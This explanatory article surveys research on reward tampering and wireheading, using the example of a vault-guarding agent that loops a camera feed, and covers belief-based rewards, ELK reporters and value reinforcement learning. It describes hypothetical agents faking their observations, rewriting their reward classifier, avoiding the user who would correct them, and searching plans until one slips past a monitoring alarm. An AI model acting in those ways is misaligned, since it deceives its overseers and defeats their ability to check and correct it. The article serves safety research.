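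This agent can fake the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone, so it may still know that the diamond is gone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see whether the diamond is there. A knowledge-seeking agent guarding the diamond would have good reason to keep the camera working but no particular reason to stop the thief.

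### Scoring histories and scoring models

Two proposals from the same period give the agent a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The agent applies the rule itself instead of waiting for a reward.

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes observation-utility agents, which score the whole history of their actions and observations. Their utility function could assign 0 to any history that contains the command to loop the camera, however good the picture looks afterwards. The paper also describes agents that start with a pool of possible utility functions and use the history to update the probability of each.

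The forum post *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* objects that a utility function over histories still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside. But the history also includes the agent's actions, and it is the agent's only evidence about tonight's diamond. Writing the rule is the harder problem. Everitt and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper on reward tampering that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a rule that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy would prevent this kind of tampering. But an owner who could write such a rule could program the policy directly and would not need the agent to find one.

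Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent score its model of the world. The agent first finds the model q that best explains its history h. The model has hidden internal states, and the agent usually can't be sure which sequence of them, z, has occurred. It therefore scores each possible sequence and takes the average:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z), summed over all z.

If only one yes-or-no variable matters, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, the sum reduces to the probability that the answer is yes.

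Hibbard compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness by that belief. The false scenes he sees when watching a film do not change what he believes about the dogs.

He tested the idea on paper with two small examples. In one, the agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the current value of a variable in the environment. The variable can change at random every fourth step, so an agent that keeps watching is right three times in four and guesses the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If the agent overwrote its own observations, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it leaves them alone.

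Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove a general result. His agents also avoid the delusion box because they need fresh information, and he notes that this reason disappears in a world the agent can predict perfectly. The vault example does not depend on that reason, because looping the feed does not raise the agent's estimate of the probability that it still has the diamond.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

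Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting the image classifier so that every picture earns 1. Or it can tamper with the function's input, as it does when it loops the feed and leaves the classifier unchanged.

They illustrate both with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The reward at each step is meant to be the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In the version with a modifiable reward function, two tiles store how much a rock and a diamond are worth. Standing on a tile switches its number between −1 and +1. The numbers start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks, but visiting a tile that represents the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent that plans perfectly sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything.

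The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores the outcome with the reward function it has now, rather than the one it would have by then. The agent gains nothing by rewriting the classifier, because the current classifier still gives 0 to a picture of an empty pedestal.

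Such an agent may still try to protect its current reward function, because its future reward function will guide its later actions. In the gridworld, an agent that does this avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects it on its way and it gathers diamonds.

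Their argument for the second design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores states of the world rather than its own future contents. Both assumptions can fail; for instance, an agent might rewrite its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. For the agent that protects its reward function, they also assume that the function carries no information about what will happen next.

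None of this stops the loop, because the present classifier detects a diamond in the forecast picture and scores it 1. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say their SmartVault already works this way, since it scores forecast videos with a model of people's present judgments. The ELK problem remains even with this remedy in place.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures taped to the camera lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds the agent observes in the goal area, so the agent earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then going there.

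If the agent relies on the same camera as the reward function, faking the view also stops the agent from seeing where it is going. An agent with a separate camera doesn't have this problem. For example, a guard could loop the owner's feed and still see through its own camera.

Everitt and colleagues build on Hibbard's answer. The agent keeps a belief state, a summary of its history that it uses to predict what it will observe. Its reward is computed from this belief state rather than from the raw picture. An agent that knows it taped a diamond to the lens has no reason to believe there is a diamond in the goal area.

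This removes the incentive to tamper with the input under several conditions:

- The reward function that reads the beliefs stays fixed.
- The model that produces the beliefs affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent plans as though its present model would guide all its later actions.
- The agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.
- The reward function interprets the beliefs correctly.

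The third condition holds in the gridworld. The view starts out clear, and an attempt to add a fifth fake clears it again, so a model can better predict what the view will then show if it stores where the real diamonds are. Likewise, if the loop in the vault might end, storing that the pedestal is empty can improve the model's predictions. If no possible future observation would reveal the theft, training the model to predict observations doesn't reward it for storing that fact.

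The fixed reward function can also give wrong values if the model changes how it represents beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of one model that represents "90 per cent sure of state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and another that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose the guard's model changed in this way after further training and the reward function did not. Every probability would then be reversed, and the forecast would be 0.5 for bolting the door and 10 for looping the feed.

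### What the forecast becomes

Here are the values of three plans under each way of scoring them. In the added plan, the agent rewrites the classifier and lets the thief take the diamond. We assume the rewriting always works.

| Plan | Reward as received | Present reward function applied to future pictures | Believed chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
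| Rewrite the classifier | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop the feed | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |

In the last column, an alarm set at 5 rings for both kinds of tampering. A better bolt, which holds 99 per cent of the time, is worth 9.9 by this measure, while the loop is still worth 0. The forecast therefore distinguishes the two cases, which an ordinary critic cannot do. The agent also has no reason to choose the loop.

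The agent can't raise its expected belief that the diamond is there by faking the camera feed. Suppose the thief leaves the diamond behind 30 per cent of the time. If the agent loops the feed, it sees a diamond whether or not the thief took it, so the picture is no evidence and the belief stays at 0.3. With a working camera, the belief would go to 1 three times in ten and to 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.3, though what the agent sees can help it decide what to do next.

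A critic can learn this value with the usual TD update, using the believed probability in place of the measured reward. This avoids the earlier dilemma about recording a "diamond present" signal.

The forecast now warns of lost diamonds, not of tampering. If the agent bolts the door and also loops the camera feed, the value is still 9.5 and the alarm stays silent. The forecast also doesn't help when the agent is mistaken. If a thief loops the feed without the agent noticing, both the agent and the owner believe that the diamond is safe. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have much simpler problems, like a person who might shoot himself while drying his hair because he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

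### Someone has to supply the map

To get the 0 in the last column, we have to assume that something can read "the diamond is gone" from the agent's internal state. We call this the map because it maps internal states to answers about the diamond.

The map is sometimes easy to write because programmers can write the model themselves. Hibbard mentions chess, where they know the environment completely. An owner who wrote the vault's model by hand could include a variable named "diamond in vault" and read its value. But she would also have to include every way of tampering. If her model omits the camera cable, the variable will show that the diamond is safe even when the footage is looped.

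A learned model could include the cable and much else that she has never thought of, but its variables would be unnamed. Hibbard proposes that the designers provide specifications, which might be descriptions, images or sounds, and that the agent match them to structures in its model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. He says that the match may fail, and he assumes that the agent has algorithms for matching without discussing how they would work.

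For a learned model, most of the problem is meeting that assumption. ARC uses the term "reporter" for a map that answers "Is the diamond in the vault?" from a model's internal state. Training could produce either of the two kinds of reporter introduced at the start.

| Map | Value of bolting | Value of looping |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, which reports what the model's state implies | 9.5 | 0 |
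| Human simulator, which reports what a person watching the screen would conclude | 9.5 | 9.9 |

With the human simulator, the value of looping returns to its original level. Even if the agent's beliefs are perfectly accurate and the reward depends only on them, the map uses the wrong part of those beliefs.

So the new forecast flags the loop only if the map already does. An owner with a direct translator could ask it about each plan and reject the loop without computing any value. The forecast would still be useful for combining the answers for all the future hours into one probability-weighted number, but it depends on the translator for honest answers.

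Computing value from beliefs therefore doesn't avoid the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. When ARC announced its report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which launched its contest, ARC said it could still describe a case where each training strategy it had thought of would fail.

This dependence also means that progress on ELK would help with computing value from the agent's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues suggest that honest answers to even the narrowest questions may be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very general and powerful AI.

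### Learning the utility function from rewards

The agent might be able to work out the right map from its rewards. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, rather than as the thing to maximise. The agent has a list of candidate functions that score states of the world, and it assigns each function a probability.

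Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further safeguard, an agent that computes value from its beliefs about the world always assigns the same values as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, because it can manufacture evidence. In their chess example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to a function that scores losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing at +1. Both score a neutral position at 0. The agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits that report, and it scores losing at +1, so the agent prefers to lose.

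Their safeguard restricts which actions the agent may choose. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent compares the reward it expects to observe with the reward that its current beliefs about the utility function imply for that state. If the two differ in any of these states, the agent may not take the action. Among the remaining actions, it maximises utility according to its current beliefs. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

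In the vault example, suppose the agent gives equal probability to two functions, one that scores the real diamond and one that scores the picture. Evidence from nights without tampering fits both equally well.

| Way of scoring | Bolt the door | Loop the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reward after looping count as evidence | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Keep the present probabilities | 9.5 | 4.95 |
| Apply the safeguard | 9.5 | Not allowed |

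The safeguard works here because the agent is certain to observe a reward of 1 while the loop is running, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only one half. The agent doesn't have to recognise the loop as tampering. Everitt and Hutter see this as a main advantage, since designers don't have to find out whether an opaque model thinks it has modified its sensors.

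The method's test used a toy world with 20 states, 10 candidate functions and four settings for the reward sensor, one of which always reported the maximum reward. The ordinary agent always chose that setting. The safeguard usually restricted the protected agent to states where the sensor was accurate. The designers had to identify some states where the sensor was certain to be accurate, and two well-chosen states were enough to work out the right probabilities for all 10 functions.

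The method fails if every candidate function scores the picture, because the two forecasts then agree while the loop is running, and the loop is allowed at its full value of 9.9. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that a function scoring the observed reward will fit the evidence whether or not the agent has tampered, and suggest that a low starting probability might keep it harmless. For a neural network, each candidate is a possible map from the internal state, so at least one map has to identify the diamond correctly. Everitt and Hutter leave this matching of concepts, known as ontology identification, as an open problem, and Christiano and colleagues call it a crucial part of ELK. The theory also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

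### Whether a rough map is enough

The owner may not need a perfect map. Looping is worth 0 and bolting is worth 9.5, which leaves plenty of room for error.

Everitt and Hutter prove a simple version of this. If tampering with the sensor can change a state's utility by at most ε, it can change the value of an action by at most ε. Over the vault's discounted future, an hourly error of ε adds up to at most 10ε. If a map wrongly gave the loop 0.05 an hour, the loop's value would be 0.5. Even an error of 0.4 an hour would bring it to 4, so the alarm would still ring and the agent would still bolt the door.

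A rough map could also be right about the loop by relying on a crude cue. Suppose it has learned to use the part of the model that represents a hard, bright object on the pedestal. After a plain loop the pedestal is empty, so the map correctly indicates that the diamond is gone.

But the theorem requires a limit on the error in every state the agent could bring about, and a test on ordinary nights measures only the average error in the states that occurred. The map that detects a hard, bright object would pass such a test, yet it would also give a high score to a glass copy. An agent that maximises the map's score has a reason to find the copy, just as it once had a reason to find the loop. Everitt and colleagues likewise warn that an agent may "game" the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

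To see the effect of searching, suppose the map's scores for plans that lose the diamond follow a bell curve around the correct value of 0, with a standard deviation of 2. About one such plan in 160 scores above 5, so an alarm set at 5 would catch more than 99 per cent of them if the plan were chosen without using the map. About one in a million scores above 9.5, so an agent that searches ten million of these plans for the highest score will find around ten that look better than the bolt.

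The frozen critic in the Game24 experiment failed in a similar way. Searching harder doesn't always cause such failures, as the robot planners showed, and a plan must be physically possible to exploit anything. A rough map may therefore work well for an agent that considers few plans, or whose plans resemble those people used to check the map.

The owner can reduce the pressure on the map by using it only as an alarm and letting the agent choose plans by some other measure. The map's errors then matter only when the agent happens to choose a plan that the map misjudges. But if she rejects each plan that sets off the alarm and asks for another, she is also searching for a plan that gets past it. If every plan on offer loses the diamond, one will get past the alarm after about 160 tries on average.
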